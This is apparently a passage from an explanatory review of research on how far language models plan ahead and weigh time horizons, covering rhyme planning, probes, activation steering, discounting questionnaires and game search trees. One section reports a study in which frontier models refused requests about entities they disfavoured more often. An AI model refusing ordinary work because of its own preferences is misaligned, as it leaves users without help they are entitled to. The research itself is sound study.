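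In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a second network that approximates part of the model's computation with 30 million features. A feature is a component of the activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound.

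Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote towards "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed to suit that ending. When the researchers tried to replace both words with "green", steering had an effect only at the line break.

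Claude could also write towards a word that didn't rhyme. The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, Claude originally ended with a "peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote about a meadow.

This is strong evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme early and uses it to write the line, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either Claude had no plan or their tools missed it. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Claude is a closed model, so later studies used models with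 openly available parameters.

### Writing towards a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). They argue that reading a future word from a model's internal state with a probe isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could probably also predict the next few numbers of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

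Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to prepare for only one word. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the verb before it, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

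When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed features for the planned word, the models became less likely to write "an". Boosting those features to five times their usual strength helped on examples that the models had previously got wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tested whether a feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words go together. The effect was much weaker when they prevented the model's other features from responding to the change, so much of the influence must pass through other features, such as those that promote a particular article.

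The same models prepared much less when writing couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the first line and copy its rhyme sound. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the two largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it any more likely than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning. A minority of couplets did show it over a few words. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

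Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, which tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. For each model, they averaged the activations over first lines with one rhyme, such as "pain", and subtracted the average for lines with another, such as "sick". Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token steered the model from one rhyme to the other. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in a few that were already poor at rhyming.

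To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. In one couplet, the second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", written to rhyme with "brick". If the model still tends to finish this line with a word that rhymes with "brick", the earlier words must lead towards that rhyme. All the models returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written while a model was steered towards a different rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates. Steering towards a different answer to a question also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal.

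These results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. In Hanna and Ameisen's test of backward planning, the model still had access to the first line and the steering remained on, so it had a strong source for the rhyme whatever the other words were. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test can detect even a weak influence from the second line.

The push also seems to begin late in the line. Under steering, the line about the house still began "And stood for years, enduring", then ended with "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". In Gemma2 9B, replacing the output of two attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between positions, reproduced 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. Those heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Both studies are therefore consistent with models that prepare only the last few words of a line.

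### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

In Claude, the planned word was active at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families in *Where's the Plan?*. They first trained probes to read the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. The probes did far better than similar probes on ordinary text, which at eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. In all three families, the signal was stronger in larger models.

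Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". While a model was continuing from the "doom" line, they copied in activations from the "dread" line and counted how often the output rhymed with "dread". This table gives the rates for four of the models, with activations copied from every layer at one position.

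| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model of the 14 in which changing the line break had a large effect. Five attention heads, around the middle of its 62 layers, copy the rhyme from the last word of the line to the line break. The other models at most encode the rhyme at the line break but don't use it there, and go back to the original word when they need the sound. The line break may encode the rhyme only because it attends to the word before it.

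The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the exact rates are uncertain. It also counted final rhymes, not changes to the words before them, so it doesn't establish that Gemma-3-27B writes towards the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' test with the deleted first line gives some evidence that it does. Ma and Rui acknowledge that copying in activations might create an influence that the line break doesn't have when the model runs normally.

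### What counts as planning

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2, so the two studies largely agree about where an intervention works. But Maar and colleagues call the rhyme at the last word a plan, while Ma and Rui call it something the model looks up later.

Ma and Rui's description is the safer account of the last word. Replacing the activations of "doom" with those of "dread" is much like changing the prompt, so even a model that improvised would rhyme with the new word. An intervention there shows planning only if it also changes the words that lead up to the rhyme.

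Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a stricter definition of planning. A feature must promote a later word, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the text. Choosing "an" before "accountant" could not count as planning under this definition, because there is no token between the two words.

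They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No part of that line met their definition of planning. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, when the model combined the rhyme sound with the idea of compulsion from "had to grab". Claude therefore seems to plan the couplet, whereas Gemma-2-2B seems to improvise it. The models may differ, but the researchers used different sets of features for each, and a plan that no feature captures would look like improvisation.

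Gemma-2-2B sometimes met the definition when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1 because it counts from 0. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that the model would write eight tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. But the request mentions the second element, so the feature might represent part of the instructions rather than a token the model has chosen. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the planned token appears in the prompt, but this rule doesn't exclude cases where the prompt expresses a related idea in different words.

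In both code and poetry, instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) seemed to strengthen preparation that was already there. The untuned Gemma-2-2B did worse than the tuned version on programs that involved planning, but just as well on improvised ones. Maar and colleagues also found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models.

### The next event in a story

A plot can give a model reason to prepare much further ahead than a rhyme does. Jung and colleagues had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories of about 12 main events each. They classified each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship, the physical world, or more than one of these.

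Probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. They might do so even if the model hadn't planned four events, because the text so far gives clues to what comes next. If two friends have just quarrelled, anyone reading the story might expect a scene about their relationship. Jung and colleagues therefore compared the probes with predictors that used only the text so far. The probes did significantly better than both main text predictors only for the next event.

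Steering OLMo-3.1-32B towards social events (those that change relationships) raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away from them lowered it by 24. Stronger steering had larger effects but sometimes made the text repetitive or incoherent. In Gemma-4-31B, probes could identify the coming event about as well, but strong steering in either direction reduced the share of social events and often ruined the writing. Gemma may not use the information, or the intervention may just have been too crude.

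Even the result for OLMo doesn't show that the model stored a plan, because Jung and colleagues changed the activations at every token. Steering every token towards relationships would produce more scenes about them even if the model planned no further than the current sentence.

### Looking for the answer during written reasoning

Many deployed models write out a chain of thought, so they don't have to prepare a whole answer internally. Xu, Yu and colleagues (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, 2026) asked how much of the outcome a model already encodes while it is reasoning. They trained probes on 12 kinds of task to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer from the model's internal states. They used Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks.

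In the parity task, the model counts how many times a digit appears in a list and says whether the total is even or odd. The whole list is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed from the start. But just before the model counted the last digit in the list, the probes were still at chance, scoring 0.51 for both models. Right afterward, they scored 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. In a task about whether two points in a network were connected, the probes could likewise detect the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

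On easier tasks, such as questions about everyday knowledge and an exam-style test called MMLU, the probes could detect something about the answer near the start of the reasoning. On almost every task, these early predictions were still less accurate than the model's answers without a chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough impression from familiar patterns, not the result of a plan. The signal was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B could skip it on 16% of the everyday questions and 12% of the MMLU questions, but on none of the parity questions, and its average accuracy over all the tasks hardly changed.

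The paper concludes that models have a "myopic planning horizon", but the parity result supports only the narrower claim that the models can't work out the answer internally before they count. A shopkeeper who decides to count crates one by one has a plan, even though he won't know the total until he reaches the last crate. The same distinction between having a plan and knowing its result applies to the star graphs in *The Depth Ceiling*, where models could follow far more steps in writing than they could internally.

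The other probes come closer to testing for a plan of the reasoning itself. For the smaller model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for later tokens. The probes could predict further ahead on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. They generally couldn't predict how long the reasoning would be, except on parity, where a longer list simply takes longer to count. These results are reasonable evidence that the models don't plan their reasoning in detail beforehand, but they don't rule out a loose plan, such as deciding to count first and then check whether the total is even.

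### From tokens to days

Language models sometimes prepare for words beyond the next token, so the simplest version of the planning explanation, that they never do, is wrong. A Qwen3 model chooses "an" because it is preparing to write "accountant", and Claude 3.5 Haiku can write most of a line of verse to suit the line's last word. But the preparation that researchers can confirm by intervening on a model usually covers a few words, or at most a line of verse. Current systems might prepare further ahead, since several of these studies found stronger signs of preparation in larger models, and the largest open model they tested has 70 billion parameters.

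Preparing for a rhyme is also only part of the planning a business needs. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" available at the line break, which is a little like considering two options, but the experiment doesn't show that it worked out what line each would lead to and compared the results. The shop agent would have to work out how the clearance sale and the restocking would each affect its money and stock, then compare them.

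The number of tokens a model prepares in advance cannot be converted into the number of days ahead it can plan. If an agent has already written that December will be busy, it can order forty crates for that month with almost no internal lookahead.

Preparing text only a short way ahead therefore can't explain the sale by itself when the agent can reason in writing. This limit matters more when the agent has to choose immediately or never starts to write about December. In the latter case, the agent might not have noticed that the question needed working out, or its training might have given it no reason to consider December.

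Training could also explain why models prepare text only a short way ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn, so it learns to plan only after simpler ways of reducing errors run out. As with the path-star graphs, next-token training supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They think reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan. None of these studies trained the same model both ways to test that idea. Until someone does, evidence that a model prepares only a few words ahead fits both the planning explanation and the version of the training explanation in which the objective never taught the model to plan.

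## How models represent and choose between time horizons

A model can prepare a rhyme by representing only a word it will write later, but it needs some representation of calendar time to choose between selling stock today and keeping it for next month. One simple form of the planning explanation is that language models lack this representation. A shop agent that couldn't tell next week from next year would have no basis for giving next month's sales any weight.

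### Finding time spans in a model's activations

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this claim on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter model that answers without a separate stage of written reasoning. The model has 36 layers, which update its activations in sequence. The researchers used four methods to identify which layers matter when the model chooses between a short-term and a long-term option.

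The first method was a probe trained on pairs of answers without time words. In one pair, an organisation could focus on "firefighting and troubleshooting" or on "culture-building and capability development". At layer 26, the probe distinguished short-term answers from long-term ones with 99.2% accuracy. The second and third methods used gradients to estimate how much each model component contributed to a choice, first on similar answer pairs and then on investment decisions with stated time horizons. The fourth method patched the activations of one component at a time.

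All four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, but that range is more than half of the model, so the agreement is not very precise. The attention component at layer 24 stood out in every method except the probe. Patching that component alone removed more than half of the effect that changing the prompt had on the model's preference.

The probe is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. It was already right about 80% of the time at the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, so vocabulary alone could account for much of its accuracy. *What is temporal awareness?*, a web page about a research project on this subject, warns of a similar problem. In one of the project's code-writing tests, a function's name and inputs predicted the result as well as a probe of the model's activations did. The layers also represent information other than time horizons. From layers 19 to 31,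 Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of mathematical reasoning already contained an error.

The investment prompts give more direct evidence about time. They stated horizons from one second to five centuries, and the model's activations clustered by horizon, in order of length, along their directions of greatest variation. At least one small model therefore represents time, and patching suggests that it uses information from the same layers to choose.

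### From a time horizon to a choice

This ordering was unstable while the model processed the prompt. Short horizons lay at one end of the main direction at some positions and at the opposite end at others. The ordering settled at the end of the user's message, but the prompts on which the model would choose the long-term option still overlapped there with those on which it would choose the short-term one. The two groups had separated cleanly a few tokens later, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

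Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention turns a continuous time horizon into a two-way preference just before the model starts to answer. This is plausible, but the separation at the later marker was already visible in the early layers, where the model had done little processing at that position. Part of the separation may reflect features of the prompt that happen to predict the choice, such as the order of the options.

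The model has to choose one option, so reducing the horizon to a two-way preference is a fault only if the model loses information that should have decided the choice.

### Choosing an investment that pays too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models respect a time horizon by giving 30 models 960 investment prompts each. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts stated a deadline by which the investment had to pay off. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time, so the researchers counted choosing it as coherent.

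The table gives the share of answers in which four of the models chose the ten-year investment.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the middle deadlines, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mostly chose whichever option came first, which can look like guessing. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer at least 94% of the time, while the size of the larger payment made almost no difference.

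Qwen3-4B, an earlier version of the same model, chose the ten-year investment more often as the deadline got longer. Its choices depended on the length of the deadline, not on whether the money would arrive by then. Small Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering also changed their choices gradually with the deadline, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues judge them incoherent too.

None of these failures is short-horizon behaviour, because an agent that cared only about the near future would take the $20,000 and pass the test. A learned goal that undervalues the future therefore can't explain them. Missing causal knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt includes what each option pays and when. The failures fit better with a model that encodes the horizon but doesn't use it properly, or one that skips the very simple planning step of comparing the payment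 date with the deadline before choosing.

Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, made the coherent choice 95–100% of the time. This shows that they can produce the right answer when a prompt gives them the dates, but not that they are patient, since an impatient model would get the same score.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models pass only by following a fixed rule that any deadline under ten years calls for the short-term option. They cite the abrupt switch at ten years, but a model that correctly compared the dates would also switch then, because that is when the larger payment arrives. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models' answers often depended on which option came first when the deadline was 20 or 50 years, which both options meet. Moving the larger payment to year four would help distinguish the two explanations,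 since a model that compares dates should then switch at four years, while one with a fixed rule should still switch at ten.

### Keeping track of time as it passes

An agent that runs a shop also has to notice time passing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that models can't keep track of a deadline in real time, even when the models reason successfully about one counted in conversation turns. For this they cite three papers from 2025 and 2026, including Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar's study of dialogues with real-time deadlines.

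A language model receives text and has no clock of its own, so it may be unable to detect that twenty minutes have passed unless the text indicates it. An agent that misses a supplier's five o'clock cut-off for this reason lacks information about the present, which is a different problem from short-sightedness. Putting the time in each message might prevent the missed cut-off, but it wouldn't change how much weight the agent gives to next month.

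### Measuring patience with a questionnaire

If training on quick results had left a model with a general preference for the present, the model might also prefer a small payment now to a larger one later. Psychologists measure this preference in people with the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 questions such as whether someone would rather have $31 today or $85 in a week. Researchers fit the answers with the formula

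value now = reward / (1 + k × delay in days)

where a larger k means less patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to several models and compared the results with published figures for people. The last column applies the formula to a payment of $100 in 100 days.

| Respondent | k | Value now of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $29 |
| Human control group | 0.013 | $43 |
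| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $86 |

At face value, the models discount the future one-eighth to one-fifth as steeply as ordinary people do. That counts against the idea that training gives language models a general preference for the present.

A closer test of the two Qwen models did not support this result. For each question, the researchers searched for the delayed payment at which the model would switch from "now" to "later". Qwen3-4B's median k from these switching points was 0.018, making it less patient than the human controls. Qwen3-8B switched on only 8 of the 27 questions.

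Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more impatient. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that money in hand is useful for immediate needs. The researchers also asked the models to answer as a heroin patient would. In that role, Qwen3-8B chose to receive $54 in 117 days rather than the same amount immediately, and described this choice as good for impulse control. Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today but then answered "later".

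A single discount rate describes these models badly, though people aren't perfectly consistent either. The questionnaire dates from 1999, so a model may have learned what a sensible person is supposed to say from text about it in the training data. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites an opposite result from Goli and Singh, who found in 2024 that language models were less patient than people. Whether a model looks patient seems to depend a good deal on which model is tested and how the researchers ask.

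### Changing patience with a prompt

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much an instruction can change a model's answers. They gave 12 models a list of eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment soon and a payment of a few cents more in four weeks. Each model had to name the first question on which it would take the later payment. The prompt told it to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others.

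The answers could imply a discount factor from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. These two models also became more patient when the prompt cast them as a finance minister and less patient when it described a national disaster. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered.

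Mazyaki and colleagues suggest that most of the models reason in fixed ways that prevent them from taking a different attitude to time. But these models may instead have struggled with the format of the test, which required them to find the switching point in a list of eight choices and answer with only a number. The two models that responded well were both built to reason before answering, while the others had to answer without writing out any steps. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

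The results from the two models that did respond also make it hard to infer a learned goal from a questionnaire. If one sentence moves a model's answer across almost the whole scale, its answer without that sentence is weak evidence of what it would favour when running a business.

### Changing patience by steering activations

An instruction may change only which answer a model treats as appropriate. Steering the model's activations is therefore a better test of whether its internal representation of time affects its choices.

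Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the direction their probe had learned at layer 26 and added it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's activations while the model was answering. This worked best at layers 19 to 22, where the strongest setting multiplied the odds of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one by 3.4. Adding it at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate, worked poorly. The model may therefore use the information before the layer where it is easiest to read.

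Steering also changed longer answers. When asked what a team facing a major organisational challenge should focus on, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose if steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines if steered towards the short term. Another language model scored such answers on a scale from −10 to 10. At the best layers, steering shifted scores by an average of only 2 to 3 points towards the long term and 3 to 6 towards the short term. Steering wouldn't necessarily help with the deadline test, where the small model already chose the long-term option too often.

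The stronger evidence comes from Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) switched off the model's written reasoning and started with 400 questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer. For example, someone planning a roadmap could consider what the team can deliver in the next 30 days or what position it wants in ten years. Mráz and Shenk computed their steering direction by subtracting the model's average activations on the short-term answers from its average on the long-term ones, much as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes.

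On 100 new questions of the same kind, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer about 77% of the time. With the strongest steering at layer 44, it chose that answer 93% of the time when steered towards the long term and 34% of the time when steered towards the short term.

They then moved to a task that hadn't been used to build the direction. The prompt described a user who had been offered one sum now or another after a delay, and asked which to take. The later payment ranged from 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay from an hour to ten years.

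Mráz and Shenk summarise the answers with an indifference multiplier, which estimates how many times larger the later payment must be before the model recommends waiting. Suppose that for a delay of one year the model says to take $100 now when the alternative is $150, but to wait when it is $200. The multiplier is then the midpoint between 1.5 and 2 on a logarithmic scale, which is about 1.73. The user would need roughly $173 in a year to give up $100 today. When the answers don't switch so neatly, the multiplier is

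100ᴬ

where A is the share of the tested range, again on a logarithmic scale, over which the model recommends the money now. These are the averages over all the delays, with the strongest steering at layer 40:

| Steering | Indifference multiplier | Later payment equal to $100 now | Recommended waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | $834 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | $267 | 54.7% |
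| Towards the long term | 1.12 | $112 | 80.4% |

The effect was largest at long delays. When steered towards the short term, the model chose $100 now over even $10,000 in ten years, but with long-term steering it chose the later payment once that reached about $180.

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might disrupt its answers, so Mráz and Shenk repeated the experiment with random directions of the same strength. With their own direction, the multiplier under short-term steering was between 4.6 and 14.5 times the multiplier under long-term steering, depending on the layer, compared with 0.39 to 1.69 times for random directions. Random directions sometimes made the model's choices a little more patient and sometimes a little less, and only the constructed direction shifted them consistently.

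This is good evidence that Qwen3-32B uses something related to time horizons when it recommends a payment, but it is less clear what. Mráz and Shenk point out that their long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, and their short-term ones more urgent and reactive, so the direction may carry all of these qualities. When they tested it as a probe on questions without time words, its accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. The strongest interventions were also very large, at more than a third of the size of the activations they changed.

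Even if a direction encoded only time, it wouldn't show whether a model that requires $834 later is impatient or doubts the payment will arrive. The prompt is also a request for advice about the user's money, so it measures the patience the model recommends, which may differ from the patience of its own learned goal.

With steering, the same parameters and the same facts about the offer produced much more patient advice. For this model and this task, that rules out the explanation that the unsteered model recommends money now because it can't recommend anything else. Mráz and Shenk compared interventions on one trained model, so their results don't show whether training set the model's original level of patience.

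Mráz and Shenk also tested whether steering affects planning, using TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks a model for a complete multi-day itinerary with transport, meals, accommodation and a budget. Across 180 requests, moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of commonsense checks that the itineraries passed, and steering towards the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term steering also lowered it, perhaps because the model's text was becoming incoherent. Mráz and Shenk describe the effect as moderate and don't know which checks changed. The result is only slight evidence of a link between patience and planning, because steering could improve an itinerary by making answers more systematic, without making the model look further ahead.

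### Whether stated patience predicts conduct

An AI agent running a shop could say in a questionnaire that it would wait for a larger payment, yet still hold a clearance sale to raise cash sooner. The closest tests of whether models act on their stated preferences cover which causes and outcomes they favour, so they provide only indirect evidence about patience.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues examined five frontier models. The models' preferences between entities were highly consistent across two ways of asking. When simulated users wanted donation advice, all five models gave advice that matched their preferences, without being told to act on them. They also refused requests about less-preferred entities more often.

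The models' preferences had little effect on their performance. On a benchmark of questions about short passages, two models were more accurate when a preferred entity stood to benefit, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed none. On complex agentic tasks, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences changed performance.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a report on an experiment supported by the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that their preferences were consistent. They then asked the models to write competition entries, such as essays and grant abstracts. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked high or low, such as saving 60 giant pandas.

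No model wrote reliably better when winning would lead to an outcome it preferred. The models could have written better, since telling them to try harder improved their writing. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons research. This suggests that they understood what the sponsor would do with the prize, although one commenter thought the models could probably tell that the scenario was fake.

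Some evidence points the other way. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money.

These studies mostly test whether a model works harder for something it prefers. Patience would show in which action the agent chooses. Holding a sale and placing an order may need equal effort, and an impatient agent could carry out the sale competently. The donation advice is a closer comparison because it also involves choosing between options, and the models' stated preferences predicted what they did there.

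But the models in that study gave consistent answers about their preferences. Answers about patience have been much less stable, at least in the small Qwen models. An owner could use a questionnaire to predict whether the shop agent will restock only if the agent gave roughly the same answers to reworded questions.

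## Whether written-out lookahead decides moves in games and graph tasks

A shop agent that holds a clearance sale may be wrong about its customers, or its objective may ignore next month. Board games remove much of this uncertainty. The rules specify what every move does, and only the final result counts, so no smaller, earlier reward competes with it. If a language model still plays short-sightedly, it most likely either doesn't look ahead or looks ahead and doesn't use what it finds.

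Researchers can try to distinguish these two when a model writes out its reasoning, because they can see which future moves it considered and test whether those moves affected its choice. Such tests don't completely rule out the other explanations. A model that knows the rules can still lose track of the pieces when it imagines several moves in a row. Whatever the model does wrong, its training may be why it never learned to do better.

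### Search trees from written reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. The players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Complete reasoning was available for 14 of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen3 models. The analysis of reasoning excluded the other 13, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

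GPT-5 also converted the written reasoning into search trees. The first level of a tree contains the moves the player considered, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, and the third contains the player's answers to those. Chen and colleagues checked 140 of these trees against trees made by a person. GPT-5 found 158 moves at the third level or deeper and the person found 164, so GPT-5 wasn't systematically missing deep lookahead.

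The models wrote out little deep lookahead. About 70% of the moves in the handmade trees were at the first level, and the models' average search depth was below two moves, compared with four to six for people. This comparison is loose because the human figure comes from statistical models fitted to people's moves, not from anything people wrote. A language model might also do some lookahead in its activations without writing it down.

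The number of first moves a model considered also predicted its win rate better than how deeply it searched.

### Two ways to use the same tree

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of a tree influenced the move. They compared four rules for choosing a move, all based on a heuristic h. The heuristic scores how good a position looks without further lookahead, based on features such as how central the pieces are and whether either player has four in a row.

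The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate move. The full-tree rule works backwards from the end of each branch, assuming that each player will choose the continuation that is best for them. The discount rule mixes the two:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × V(next)

V(s) is the value of position s. V(next) is the highest value among the positions that follow s in the tree if it is the model's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's. At the end of a branch, V(s) is h(s). Setting γ to 1 gives the full-tree rule, and setting it to 0 gives the myopic rule. The fourth rule ignores the tree and applies h to every legal move.

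Under each rule, the probability of choosing candidate move i is

exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + …]

so better-looking moves are more likely but not certain.

Suppose a model considers moves A and B and writes down two replies to A and one to B. The numbers below are values of h.

```
                     A: 5            B: 3
                    /    \             |
   after reply:   -4      6            2
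```

The myopic rule selects A with a probability of 88%, because 5 is more than 3. The full-tree rule values A at −4, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply worth −4, and B at 2, so it selects B more than 99% of the time. Under the discount rule, A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the preference switches from A to B when γ passes 0.25.

Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to 13 of the 14 models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B because it produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where only one rule predicted the model's move, the myopic rule did so 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for all 13 models. In an earlier study of people by van Opheusden and colleagues, by contrast, tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

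The result doesn't depend much on the choice of heuristic. When the researchers replaced h with a more general description of the board, γ was still 0 for ten models and was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. Of those three, only the model with 0.44 would prefer B in the example. The researchers also tested their method on moves simulated from each rule, and it identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 models.

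Chen and colleagues call γ a discount factor, and it multiplies a value once for every move of depth. A γ of zero means that the lookahead in the written reasoning doesn't help to predict the move. It isn't evidence of impatience here. Three pieces in a row have value only because they may lead to a win, so even the myopic rule gives weight to the future through h.

The full-tree rule may also be too strict for such incomplete trees. A player's position usually looks worse just after the opponent has moved than just after the player has. If models write out more replies to the move they favour, the rule will give that move a lower score relative to moves they barely examined. The rule could therefore predict choices badly even for a model that uses its lookahead sensibly. Simulating choices from the two rules wouldn't reveal this problem, so the conclusion needs a different kind of evidence.

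### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues got that evidence by editing a model's written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and how many moves ahead it went. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the original model and had it choose again. It could write at most 64 more tokens, so it had little room to redo the analysis.

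They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since otherwise the model could just repeat them. These are the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking:

| What the researchers deleted | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest branch for a move not chosen | 1.2% |
| Final decision and the whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0% |
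| The same, with first-step paragraphs put back | 4.1% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also put back | 3.7% |

The reasoning clearly affects the choice, because deleting the branch for the chosen move changed the model's move about a third of the time. Restoring the paragraphs that discussed only the model's own first move removed nearly all of this effect, and adding back the deeper paragraphs then made almost no difference. In the other 68% of cases, the model made the same move without the branch, but it still had the board and anything it had written about threats before it considered particular moves.

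However, the restored paragraphs could include a verdict, such as "this move looks strong". If the model reached that verdict by looking three moves ahead, the lookahead did decide the move, even though deleting it afterwards would not change the choice. The experiment would be stronger if the model had to write its verdicts again without the deeper paragraphs.

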